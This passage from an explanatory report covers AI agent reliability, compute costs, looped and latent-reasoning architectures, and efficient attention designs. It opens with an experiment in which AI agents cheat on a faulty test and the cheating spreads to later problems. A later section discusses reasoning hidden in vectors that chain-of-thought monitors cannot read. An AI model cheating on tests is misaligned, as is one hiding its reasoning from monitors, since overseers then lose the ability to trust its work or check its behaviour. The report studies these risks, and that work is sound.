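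Cheating also sometimes carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary work, because no honest program could pass the faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. About four fifths of the agents also ran on one inexpensive model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the problem is not inherent to teams. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from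 the record would stop cheating from spreading.

### What is left to try

Models could learn to allocate compute more selectively. Kaliaperumal trained a simple program to predict which majority votes were right, using signals such as how many of the four attempts agreed. Of the 50 answers it rated most reliable, 47 were correct. A system could accept those and spend its remaining compute on the other 50, of which only 15 were correct. But Kaliaperumal designed this after seeing the results and did not try it on new questions. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the typical failure is to misjudge a hard question as easy and give it too little compute. Many users complained that GPT-5's router did this. Frontier systems use simple forms of allocation, but the evidence for finer methods like Kaliaperumal's is only small-scale.

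Shared memory is a harder design problem. Kimi's subagents keep separate memories and send only relevant results to the orchestrator. This keeps the text each subagent reads short, but two subagents can repeat the same failed approach. A shared record would prevent that but could spread errors or cheats. One compromise would be to share only results that a program has checked, though this would exclude work that programs can't check.

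Keeping earlier reasoning available can greatly improve even a single agent's performance. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the test deleted its reasoning after every move and 99.9% when the model could keep that reasoning, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

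Runs lasting weeks would require far greater reliability. Toby Ord has proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task, an idea summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. Success then halves at regular intervals:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task in human time and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the measure METR uses. With GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, an agent would be 80% reliable on tasks of 44 minutes and 99% reliable only on tasks of two minutes. To complete a 40-hour task 99% of the time, an agent would need an h of about 2,760 hours, or 69 working weeks. An agent that finds and repairs its own mistakes could do better than this formula predicts, and good records help it do so. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work instead of repeatedly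 compressing everything into one summary.

### Who can afford it

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million tokens of stored input that it rereads, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A run of 100 million tokens would cost $4,000 if all of them were output and $40 if all of them were reread input. Real runs fall in between, because agents reread a great deal. Fifty attempts at the higher price would cost $200,000, which might be reasonable for a famous open problem but not for a routine bug fix.

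Developers can also trade test-time compute against training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, on one test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed ten times as many tokens to reach the same score. Training happens once, but every question uses test-time compute, so heavy use of a model favours more training. Beyond some point, extra tokens no longer make up for a weaker model.

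In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord separates the effect of reinforcement learning at a fixed number of tokens from the effect of letting the model write more. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, training added only six percentage points when the number of tokens was fixed. It also taught the model to make good use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long, and Ord attributes most of the improvement to that. He warns that if the field's progress depends on spending ever more per question, it will slow once answers cost more than they are worth.

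Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models now use more compute partly because they do larger jobs, and that unsustainable spending probably doesn't explain most recent progress. AISI's data support this, showing that the compute an agent needs rises in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A longer task therefore need not cost more relative to the wages of a human doing the same work.

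The cost of reaching a given result has also fallen quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. Each of the later model's tokens may cost more, but the saving in tokens is equivalent to doubling the budget about three times. Ord's concern therefore applies better to the first reasoning models than to those of 2026. Heavy spending at test time often gets users results earlier, before a later model can produce them more cheaply.

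## Reasoning inside the network instead of in text

Latent reasoning keeps a model's intermediate steps in its internal vectors and turns only the result into text. A model that reasons in text has to put its intermediate conclusions into tokens, which carry far less information than the vectors can. Each pass through the layers produces one token, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log2(100,000) = 16.6 bits. In gpt-oss, the vector behind that token has 2,880 numbers, or about 46,000 bits at 16 bits each. In their survey *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that most tokens in a chain of thought keep the text coherent and carry little of the reasoning.

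The comparison of bits exaggerates how much information is lost, because much of the vector is redundant and attention lets later tokens use what each layer computed for earlier ones. But a later token can use the output of layer 20 only in layer 21 or above, so a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token. Writing therefore mainly lets the network take more steps in sequence. A network of 100 layers can take 100 steps before it must produce a token, but about 100,000 steps if it writes 1,000 tokens before answering.

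### Feeding the vector back, or repeating the layers

One design skips the token and feeds the final vector back in as the next input. Hao and colleagues introduced it as Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They started with worked examples in ordinary language and, at each stage of training, replaced one written step with one or more of these vectors. They trained the model only to predict the remaining text, so a vector did not have to summarise the step it replaced, as long as it helped with what came next. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, a 2025 variant that also trains the vectors to resemble those of a model that writes out its reasoning.

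The other design is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. The network runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so 20 layers run four times act like 80. The model can still write a chain of thought, but it computes longer before each token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that the extra loops, unlike Coconut's vectors, don't lengthen the sequence the model has to read back.

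A hybrid approach keeps the token and adds the vector to it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes an August 2026 study of such a "full-bandwidth" transformer with 1 billion parameters. The model solved mathematics problems with shorter written reasoning and no loss of accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

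### Looped language models

The first looped language model of a useful size came from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers: two at the start, a core of four that repeats, and two at the end. With r loops its depth is:

depth = 2 + 4r + 2

With 32 loops, the input passes through 132 layers. Each loop also receives the original input, so that repeated processing doesn't drift away from the question. The team trained the model on about 800 billion tokens and varied the number of loops at random, so that users could later choose how long it should compute.

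On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the finished model scored 42% with 32 loops and zero with one. The one-loop score is a poor baseline because the model was rarely trained with so few loops. Geiping and colleagues therefore also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the core only once throughout. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model scored 10.2% on GSM8K and the other model 2.2%. The difference was smaller on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, where they scored 80.6% and 73.2%. The loops clearly helped, but training used about as much computation as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would have needed, so the experiment doesn't show that looping is the best use of that computation.

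Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, went much further. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both run their whole stack of layers four times. The table compares them with larger models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, before post-training.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
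|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |

Ouro does best in mathematics and worst on knowledge, and a controlled experiment explains part of this pattern. Looped and ordinary networks both stored about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, so a model with 1.4 billion parameters can hold roughly 350 megabytes of facts no matter how many times its layers run. But looping made it better at combining those facts. Geiping's model showed a similar pattern. It trailed a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model by 8.0 points on a science quiz, but by only 4.2 points when the relevant fact was included with the question.

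Ouro's mathematics scores make it look stronger than it is, because its later training stages were rich in mathematics and worked solutions. After both models had learned to write out their reasoning, Ouro 2.6B scored 50.3% on AIME 2025 and Qwen3 8B scored 66.7%. Running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation per token as running an ordinary model with more than 5 billion parameters. Ouro's memory savings, which matter on a phone, are therefore clearer than its savings in computation.

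Ideally, a looped model would stop early on easy tokens. Ouro has a small gate that estimates after each loop the probability λ of stopping there, and the model stops once the combined probability passes a threshold q:

1 − (1 − λ1)·(1 − λ2)·…·(1 − λt) ≥ q

If λ is 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the combined probability of stopping is 0.6, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 stops there. Without a correction, the gate learned to always choose the last loop, because later loops predicted slightly better and so received more of the training, which improved them further. Zhu and colleagues countered this by rewarding the gate for spreading its choices across loops. According to Raschka, the public version still computes all four loops before selecting an output, so stopping early doesn't yet save computation.

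### What looping saves at equal cost

Each repeat of a layer takes about as much computation as a separate layer would. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice, so it needs about as much computation as a model with 44 separate layers. It also needs as much memory for attention's stored keys and values, because these differ on each pass. Its developers tried sharing the keys and values between passes, but the model got worse. They stopped at two passes because a third improved the model little and made training slower and less stable.

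The fairest test gives both designs the same computation and parameter count. SMELT, a September 2026 study summarised by Raschka, ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts network twice. It narrowed the network's vectors to offset the extra computation, then added experts to restore the parameter count. In experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, the looped network needed an estimated 6.8 to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. That is equivalent to having 1.07 to 1.22 times as much compute, a smaller gain than public improvements to the core algorithm bring in a typical year.

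*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) gives much larger figures, citing unnamed studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. SMELT is the better guide because it holds computation per token, parameters and memory roughly equal.

The benefit of looping may depend on model size, so testing only small models could lead a laboratory to drop a design that works in larger ones. In a 2025 study of Mixture-of-Recursions, a design that chooses how many loops each token gets, the ordinary transformer performed better at 135 million parameters, but the looped one matched or outperformed it in larger models.

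### Why these models are hard to train

Backpropagation trains a network by working backwards from its error through every step that led to it. In a looped network, the correction signal passes through the same layers repeatedly. After 32 passes, the signal has grown 21-fold if each pass multiplies it by 1.1, and shrunk to about 3% of its original size if each pass multiplies it by 0.9. Small imbalances that an ordinary network would tolerate can therefore ruin a looped one. The software also has to keep the intermediate results of every pass in memory until the correction is done. Geiping and colleagues limited both problems by working back through only the last eight passes.

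Their first two large runs failed anyway. In the first, each loop made the vectors for different tokens more alike, until the network produced the same vector for every token in the text. In the second, the network learned early on to ignore what the previous loop had passed to it, so 32 loops predicted no better than one. The third run succeeded with a different arrangement of the steps that rescale the vectors and a learning rate one tenth as high. The failures had not shown up in small tests, where nearly every variant worked. Zhu and colleagues also began training Ouro with eight loops, saw sudden jumps in the loss and cut the number to four after 3 trillion tokens.

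A more basic problem is that Coconut's design makes pretraining hard to parallelize. In ordinary pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so chips can process thousands of tokens at once. If each input includes the final vector from the previous position, the second token can't be processed until the first has passed through every layer. A passage of 4,096 tokens would then take 4,096 sequential runs. Recurrent depth avoids this because each loop can process all the tokens together. That is probably the main reason researchers have scaled it to larger models but kept whole-vector feedback to small ones.

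Training text also contains no examples of latent reasoning. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that models are so good at written chain of thought partly because people have written down so much of their own thinking. Nobody can supply a comparable collection of useful vectors.

Reinforcement learning is also difficult in practice. Ouro's developers got no gain from it, partly because the standard software for generating answers quickly is designed for models in which every token takes the same path through the network. Four months later, *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reported success by rewarding the intermediate loops too. Its version of Ouro 2.6B solved 26.7% of the AIME 2026 problems, compared with 3.3% for Qwen3 4B after ordinary reinforcement learning. The contest has only 30 problems, so this is a difference between eight correct answers and one, and Ouro used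 considerably more computation per token.

### Tiny models that solve puzzles

The most striking claims for latent reasoning come from much smaller networks that write no text. They take in a whole puzzle, such as a Sudoku, and repeatedly revise a draft solution. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, released in June 2025 with 27 million parameters, had a reported score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced it with the simpler Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and scored 45%, more than several large language models of the time.

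Later experiments suggest that much of this had other causes. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that the hierarchical model scored 32% on puzzles that had never been public. An ordinary transformer of the same size, using the same procedure, came within about 5 points. Repeatedly revising the draft answer did help, and a single revision added 13 points. Most of that benefit came from revising during training, since a model trained to revise scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision, even when neither revised its answers in testing.

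Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) analyzed a published version of the 7-million-parameter model in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. It scored 40% by voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and 29.25% with a single attempt. With voting, the first recursion step gave 38.25%, and the later steps together added about two points. When the researchers replaced each puzzle's identification number with a wrong one, the score fell to zero. The model learns the rule behind each number from the puzzle's example pairs during training and doesn't see those pairs when it answers, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

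These results count against deep reasoning on ARC-AGI-1, but not on every puzzle. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, cite work in which running the tiny model far longer than in training kept raising the number of hard Sudokus it solved. Filling in one cell of a Sudoku constrains the next, so a long sequence of steps has something to do. Their own contribution shows how easily a loop overfits. The plainest version, with one network and one internal state s, solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 52 to 57% of new ones. Their remedy blends each new output f into a running average:

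new s = (1 − a)·s + a·f

The rate a ranges from 1, which keeps only the latest output, to 1/49, which averages over dozens of steps. The model must read its answer from the slow half of the state, so a quickly formed result can't reach the output directly. At equal size and computation, this design scored 3.8 points higher than the Tiny Recursive Model on hard Sudokus.

BDH-CQ, which the company Pathway published in August 2026, removes the dependence on puzzle numbers. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a model of 150 million parameters that reads a puzzle's example pairs one by one and updates a memory S after each. It then revises its internal workspace H in a loop while the memory stays fixed:

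new H = F(H, S)

The weights don't change, so the model can attempt a puzzle it has never trained on. It solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%, with two attempts at each. Each puzzle took 0.85 seconds on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, which works out to about $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% at its low setting, at about 11 times the cost per puzzle. This compares Pathway's hardware cost with OpenAI's selling price, and a model specialized for puzzles with a general one.

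The model's mistakes suggest that it has not learned general procedures. After seeing examples of two to four bars sorted by height, it sorted six bars correctly in 29 of 36 cases but eight bars in only 1 of 24. In a follow-up, adding one example with eight bars raised the result from 0 to 13 out of 24. Pathway keeps the exact design secret, and the two outside researchers who audited the score are co-authors of the paper. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, says in Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* that he replicated the score himself. The evidence for BDH-CQ so far comes only from puzzles at small scale, but Pathway plans to scale the architecture to 600 billion parameters and build a language model with it.

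### GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of its development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains the alarm that followed. "Neuralese" is researchers' name for reasoning in vectors that people can't read, and many safety researchers had hoped that no leading company would move towards it.

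Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4." He didn't deny that Astra loops. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible.

Astral Codex Ten explains why the figure matters. If a four-layer network runs its middle two layers three times, data pass through eight layers, which for monitoring purposes is the same as building eight separate layers. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, but if it was 120 layers, Astra could have at most 240 steps between one token and the next, whether through loops or separate layers. Astra would still have to write down intermediate results for a problem that needs 10,000 steps in sequence. Outsiders can't check the figure, though, and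 Raschka notes that it would also fit a model with no loops and up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

Recurrent depth is therefore probably in use at the frontier in a modest form, but OpenAI has not confirmed this outright. Long reasoning in vectors fed back into the model has been shown only at small scale. Raschka expects that better training recipes and data account for most of Astra's improvement, and SMELT's small savings support that view. Astra also came from a record training run.

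### What models can do without writing

The best way to see how much reasoning happens inside a network is to make the model answer at once, without a chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt did this with mathematics problems in Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, solved half of the problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that Anthropic's best models could solve half the time had been doubling every nine months, a pace that would have brought it to about seven minutes by the time of Astra's release.

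*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study with a broader set of tasks, forecast slower growth: its median prediction was that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. Three months later, the same researchers tested Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set, but the central estimate for 2026 is roughly what the researchers had expected for 2030. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated about 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

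Astra improved most on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of references from one entry to the next. Extra depth would produce that pattern, but better pretraining may explain more of the rise. The horizon had been growing for years in Anthropic's models before anyone reported loops in frontier models. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that improved pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't reason in words. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A network can evidently learn to do more in each layer without adding layers.

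### The case for restraint

Developers read the chain of thought, usually with the help of another model, to catch bad behaviour and to find out afterwards why it happened. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this kind of monitoring may not last, because it depends on how companies currently train their models. If latent reasoning replaced the text, monitors would have only lists of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably.

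Greenblatt wrote that the report about Astra, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard, with technical specifications as well as political will.

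OpenAI accepts that readable reasoning is worth protecting. Since its first reasoning model, it has tried not to train the chain of thought directly, so that a model has no incentive to hide anything there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki attributes the decline to causes other than architecture. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and with better pretraining they need to write less. Raschka adds that stronger models have always written shorter chains of thought because they make fewer mistakes.

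This is a good defence of Astra's design, since doubling the depth is a small change compared with the thousands of runs through the network in a long chain of thought. It is less reassuring about the future, because if ordinary progress makes written reasoning less informative, developers have more reason to avoid designs that would add to the loss. Some of that loss may be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that post-training aimed at readable reasoning could largely restore it in models that had lost it and improve it in others.

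The wording of a standard would determine which of these methods it allows. A ban on loops would rule out Ouro's design but permit an ordinary network with 1,000 layers, which could do just as much unseen reasoning. A limit on the number of steps between readable tokens would treat both designs alike, allowing the two or four loops that developers now find worthwhile but not a model that passes 1,000 vectors back to itself before writing a word. Neither rule would restrict the gains from pretraining. A limit on what a model can do without writing would restrict them, but it would amount to a limit on capability in general, much like the common limits on loss that Pachocki proposed in November.

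Laboratories currently give up little by limiting latent reasoning. Two passes save perhaps a tenth of the training compute, and nobody has shown publicly that much longer latent reasoning works in a large language model. But companies also have a commercial reason to go further. Kahn notes that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy through distillation. If a laboratory solved the training problems and found that long latent reasoning needed several times less compute than reasoning in text, a voluntary standard would have to hold despite that advantage. Companies could agree on a standard far more easily before then.

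## Changing the network: sparsity, cheaper attention and added memory

Looping makes a network compute longer for each token. Most other recent design changes in open models make each token cheaper, by reducing one of three costs of the standard transformer:

- The network uses every parameter for every token, so doubling its size doubles the arithmetic.
- Attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length.
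- Every layer keeps a key and a value for each token it has read, so memory use also grows with the text.

Mixture of experts reduces computation by using only some of the model's parameters for each token. Sparse attention mainly reduces the number of comparisons between tokens, and linear attention removes the growing store of keys and values from the layers that use it.

### Many experts, few at work

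In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router scores every expert for the incoming vector x. The k experts with the highest scores process the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs E(x) using weights g derived from the scores:

output = Σ g(j)·E(j)(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Many models add one or two shared experts that process every token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains that these shared experts tend to take on the work common to nearly all tokens, so the other experts don't each have to learn it.

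Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, has 896 experts in almost every layer and sends each token to 16 of them, plus two shared ones. The table compares it with other open models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
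| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 35 |

K3 does about one twenty-seventh of the arithmetic of an ordinary "dense" network with as many parameters. But it would predict text less well than that network, so the fair comparison is with a dense network that reaches the same loss. Nesov estimates from published experiments that a dense network needs about 3 times as much compute to match the loss of a sparse one with a ratio of 8, and about 6 times as much at a ratio of 30.

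The saving requires more training data, because the ideal number of training tokens per active parameter rises by roughly the same factor. For a fixed compute budget, a sixfold rise means about 2.4 (√6) times as much text. Sparsity therefore helps less once text is scarce. It also doesn't save memory. K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips.

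Routers also tend to favour a few experts, which then get most of the training and score even higher while the others stop learning. DeepSeek addressed this by adding a correction to each expert's score, then lowering it for busy experts and raising it for idle ones by a fixed amount after every training step. With 896 experts, fixed steps either overshoot or take too long, so Moonshot calculates the correction directly from the scores in each batch.

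### Reading only part of a long text

In a model with K3's dimensions and standard attention in all 93 layers, comparing each token with the earlier ones would take as much arithmetic as using all the active parameters when the text reached about 45,000 tokens. At a million tokens, a length that agents produce when they work for hours, the comparisons would take 22 times as much.

Sparse attention reads only the stored entries that look relevant. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a recent version in which a lightweight indexer compares the new token with a short key for every stored entry and picks the 512 best matches. The layer then runs ordinary attention on those entries and on the last 128 tokens.

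The indexer still has to scan the whole text, although each comparison takes little compute. DeepSeek reduces the scanning in the second half of the network. One layer searches the whole text and selects 16,384 candidate positions, and the later indexers search only those. Lengthening the text 256-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million, then raises the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter.

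The model's long-term store is also very small, at less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. Only four of the model's 40 layers write entries to it, and the others reuse them. Three of the four write one entry for every two tokens and the fourth writes one per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, so the store grows by 890 bytes per token. Part of the saving comes from the store's use of four-bit numbers.

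DeepSeek also made reading take less compute than writing, since agents read far more than they write. The second half of the network takes its stored entries from the output of the first half, so almost all of a prompt can skip the second half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing.

### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention doesn't keep the individual keys and values at all. Standard attention passes the match between a query q and each key k through the softmax, which ties every weight to the current query. Without the softmax, the sum can be rearranged:

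output = Σ (q·k(i))·v(i) = qᵀS, where S = Σ k(i)·v(i)ᵀ

The matrix S doesn't depend on the query, so the model can add each token's contribution when the token arrives and then discard the token's key and value. In K3, S has 128 × 128 numbers for each attention head, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

The drawback is that entries interfere with each other. Suppose a program sets a variable to 3 and later to 5, and both entries use the same key, of length 1. Plain linear attention adds them and returns 8. The "delta rule" first checks what S already returns for the key and writes only the difference:

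new S = S + β·k·(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

With β = 1 the second entry adds 2, and the model correctly returns 5. Kimi Delta Attention, the version in K3, also lets each of the 128 rows of S decay at its own rate, which the model recomputes for every token.

State-space models such as Mamba come from a different line of research but also carry a fixed-size state from token to token. Mamba-2 lets its state fade but has no step for removing an outdated entry. Moonshot tested the designs on reversing a sequence, recalling the value paired with one of many keys, and tracking a stack of items. According to codepointer, Mamba-2 scored zero on all three once sequences reached 1,024 tokens, while Kimi Delta Attention matched or beat its closest rival at every length. Moonshot chose these artificial tests for its own design, and they favor models that can erase outdated entries, which Mamba-2 cannot do.

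The main difficulty is storing text in the state so that a later query can pick out one detail. A head can keep at most 128 keys fully separate, and beyond that they overlap. The raw size of the state matters less, because K3's fixed matrices take up about 207 megabytes and a million tokens of text need only about 2 megabytes.

### Hybrids

Developers get around this by keeping some full attention. K3 repeats a pattern of three Kimi Delta Attention layers and one full-attention layer. If a fraction f of the layers keeps no growing store, the growing memory shrinks by a factor of:

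saving = 1/(1 − f)

When three layers in four don't use full attention, the saving can't exceed a factor of 4. K3 has an extra full-attention layer at the end, which makes 24 out of 93, so its limit is 93/24, or about 3.9. The table uses codepointer's figures for values stored at 16 bits.

| Design with 93 layers | Growing memory per token | Total for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard keys and values in every layer | 4.6 MB | 4,600 GB |
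| Compressed keys and values in every layer | 107 KB | 107 GB |
| Compressed in 24 layers, fixed state in 69 (K3) | 28 KB | 28 GB |

Compressing the keys and values, a method DeepSeek introduced in 2024, saves far more memory than switching to a hybrid. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the hybrid even uses more memory, because it reserves space for its fixed state from the start.

K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, combines linear and sparse attention. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot kept the 69 linear layers and replaced full attention in the other 24 with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reads up to 2,048 positions. This reduces computation, but the sparse layers still need a store that grows with the text, because any earlier token might be selected later. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 are also hybrids.

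### What the theory rules out

No leading open model has dropped the growing store altogether, and there is a mathematical argument for keeping some full comparison. It concerns document-similarity tasks, such as checking whether any two of n documents have no words in common. The obvious method compares every pair, which takes about n² steps. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) showed that if a standard conjecture holds, no method can solve such tasks in substantially fewer steps as n grows. One attention layer with a single head can solve them because it compares every pair. An architecture whose work grows substantially more slowly than n² would therefore fail on some inputs, however much it is trained.

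Dubach's essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (2026) cites this and similar results and concludes that "the ceiling is proved." But the result depends on the conjecture, known as the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, and support for it has since weakened. The hypothesis follows from the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns how hard logic puzzles are to solve. SETH also implies a weaker version, ETH. In October 2026 OpenAI proved ETH false, as the title of *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) reflects, so SETH is false too. The orthogonal vectors hypothesis could still be true, but researchers can no longer support it by appealing to SETH, which most of them believed.

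Earlier that month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two similar conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). They expected that refuting the orthogonal vectors hypothesis or SETH might require other techniques, but SETH was refuted within three weeks. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) proves a lower bound for orthogonal vectors that doesn't rely on any conjecture, but it applies only to a restricted kind of circuit.

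A refutation might change little in practice. Alman and Vassilevska Williams reduced the exponent for one of their problems from 2 to 1.9992. For a million items, that saves about 1% of the steps, before counting the overhead of a more complicated method.

The bound also has limited reach. Hybrids like K3 keep some layers that compare every pair, and DeepSeek's indexer scans every earlier entry, so both still do quadratic work. A purely linear model could do the missing computation by rereading the text many times or writing a very long chain of thought. Most questions about a long text don't require comparing every pair of its parts. Full attention also has weaknesses, and the survey *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025) points out that transformers struggle with texts longer than those they trained on.

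### Facts in a lookup table

Transformers use computation to recognise fixed phrases, such as the name of a treaty, that they could look up instead. DeepSeek's Engram adds lookup tables for these phrases. At each token, the model takes the last two, three and four tokens and turns each sequence into table addresses with a hash function, a fixed formula that maps any input to a number. It fetches the vectors at those addresses, and a learned gate sets how much of them to add to the token's own vector. Two phrases can share an address, so Engram looks up each phrase in eight tables of slightly different sizes, which makes it very unlikely that two phrases share an address in all of them.

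DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two such modules, each with eight tables for each of three phrase lengths, which makes 48 tables. Each table has about 16 million entries of 256 numbers, for a total of 196 billion parameters. For each token, the model reads only 48 entries, or about 12,000 numbers.

The addresses depend only on the text, so software can fetch the entries before the network uses them. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) explains that the tables can therefore sit in cheaper storage outside the main chips. Experts are harder to move there, because the router chooses them only when the token reaches their layer.

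In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), DeepSeek compared Engram with a mixture of experts of the same total size, 27 billion parameters. It later built Engram into a released model. A related design, the memory layer, finds entries by comparing a learned query with learned keys, so it can match on meaning rather than exact wording, but software can't fetch its entries as early as Engram's. In both designs the contents stay fixed after training, unlike memory that changes during use.

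### Optimizers and connections between layers

The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at once and makes the update about equally strong in different directions, even if the raw update is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in another. This lets the network also learn from the weaker signals.

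Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon and reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that the loss never spiked. DeepSeek credits Muon with faster and more stable training of V4. *Dion3* (2026) cautions that Moonshot's success depended on K2's many small experts, which kept the matrices small, and on a way of dividing the work between chips that happened to suit Muon.

Other changes affect how layers pass on their results. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running vector. Hyper-connections keep several running vectors, four in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and mix them between layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. For *DeepSeek-V4*, it restricted the matrix of mixing weights so that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal.

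In K3, each layer instead draws selectively on the results of earlier layers, a method called Attention Residuals. Raschka reports that it gives a small but consistent improvement and takes about 4% more computation in training and 2% more in use. He notes that this is the only major change in K3's design that isn't meant to save computation.

### Lower cost or new abilities

Most of these methods therefore aim to reach the same result with less computation. DeepSeek's own tests of its models, run before post-training, show how large the savings can be.

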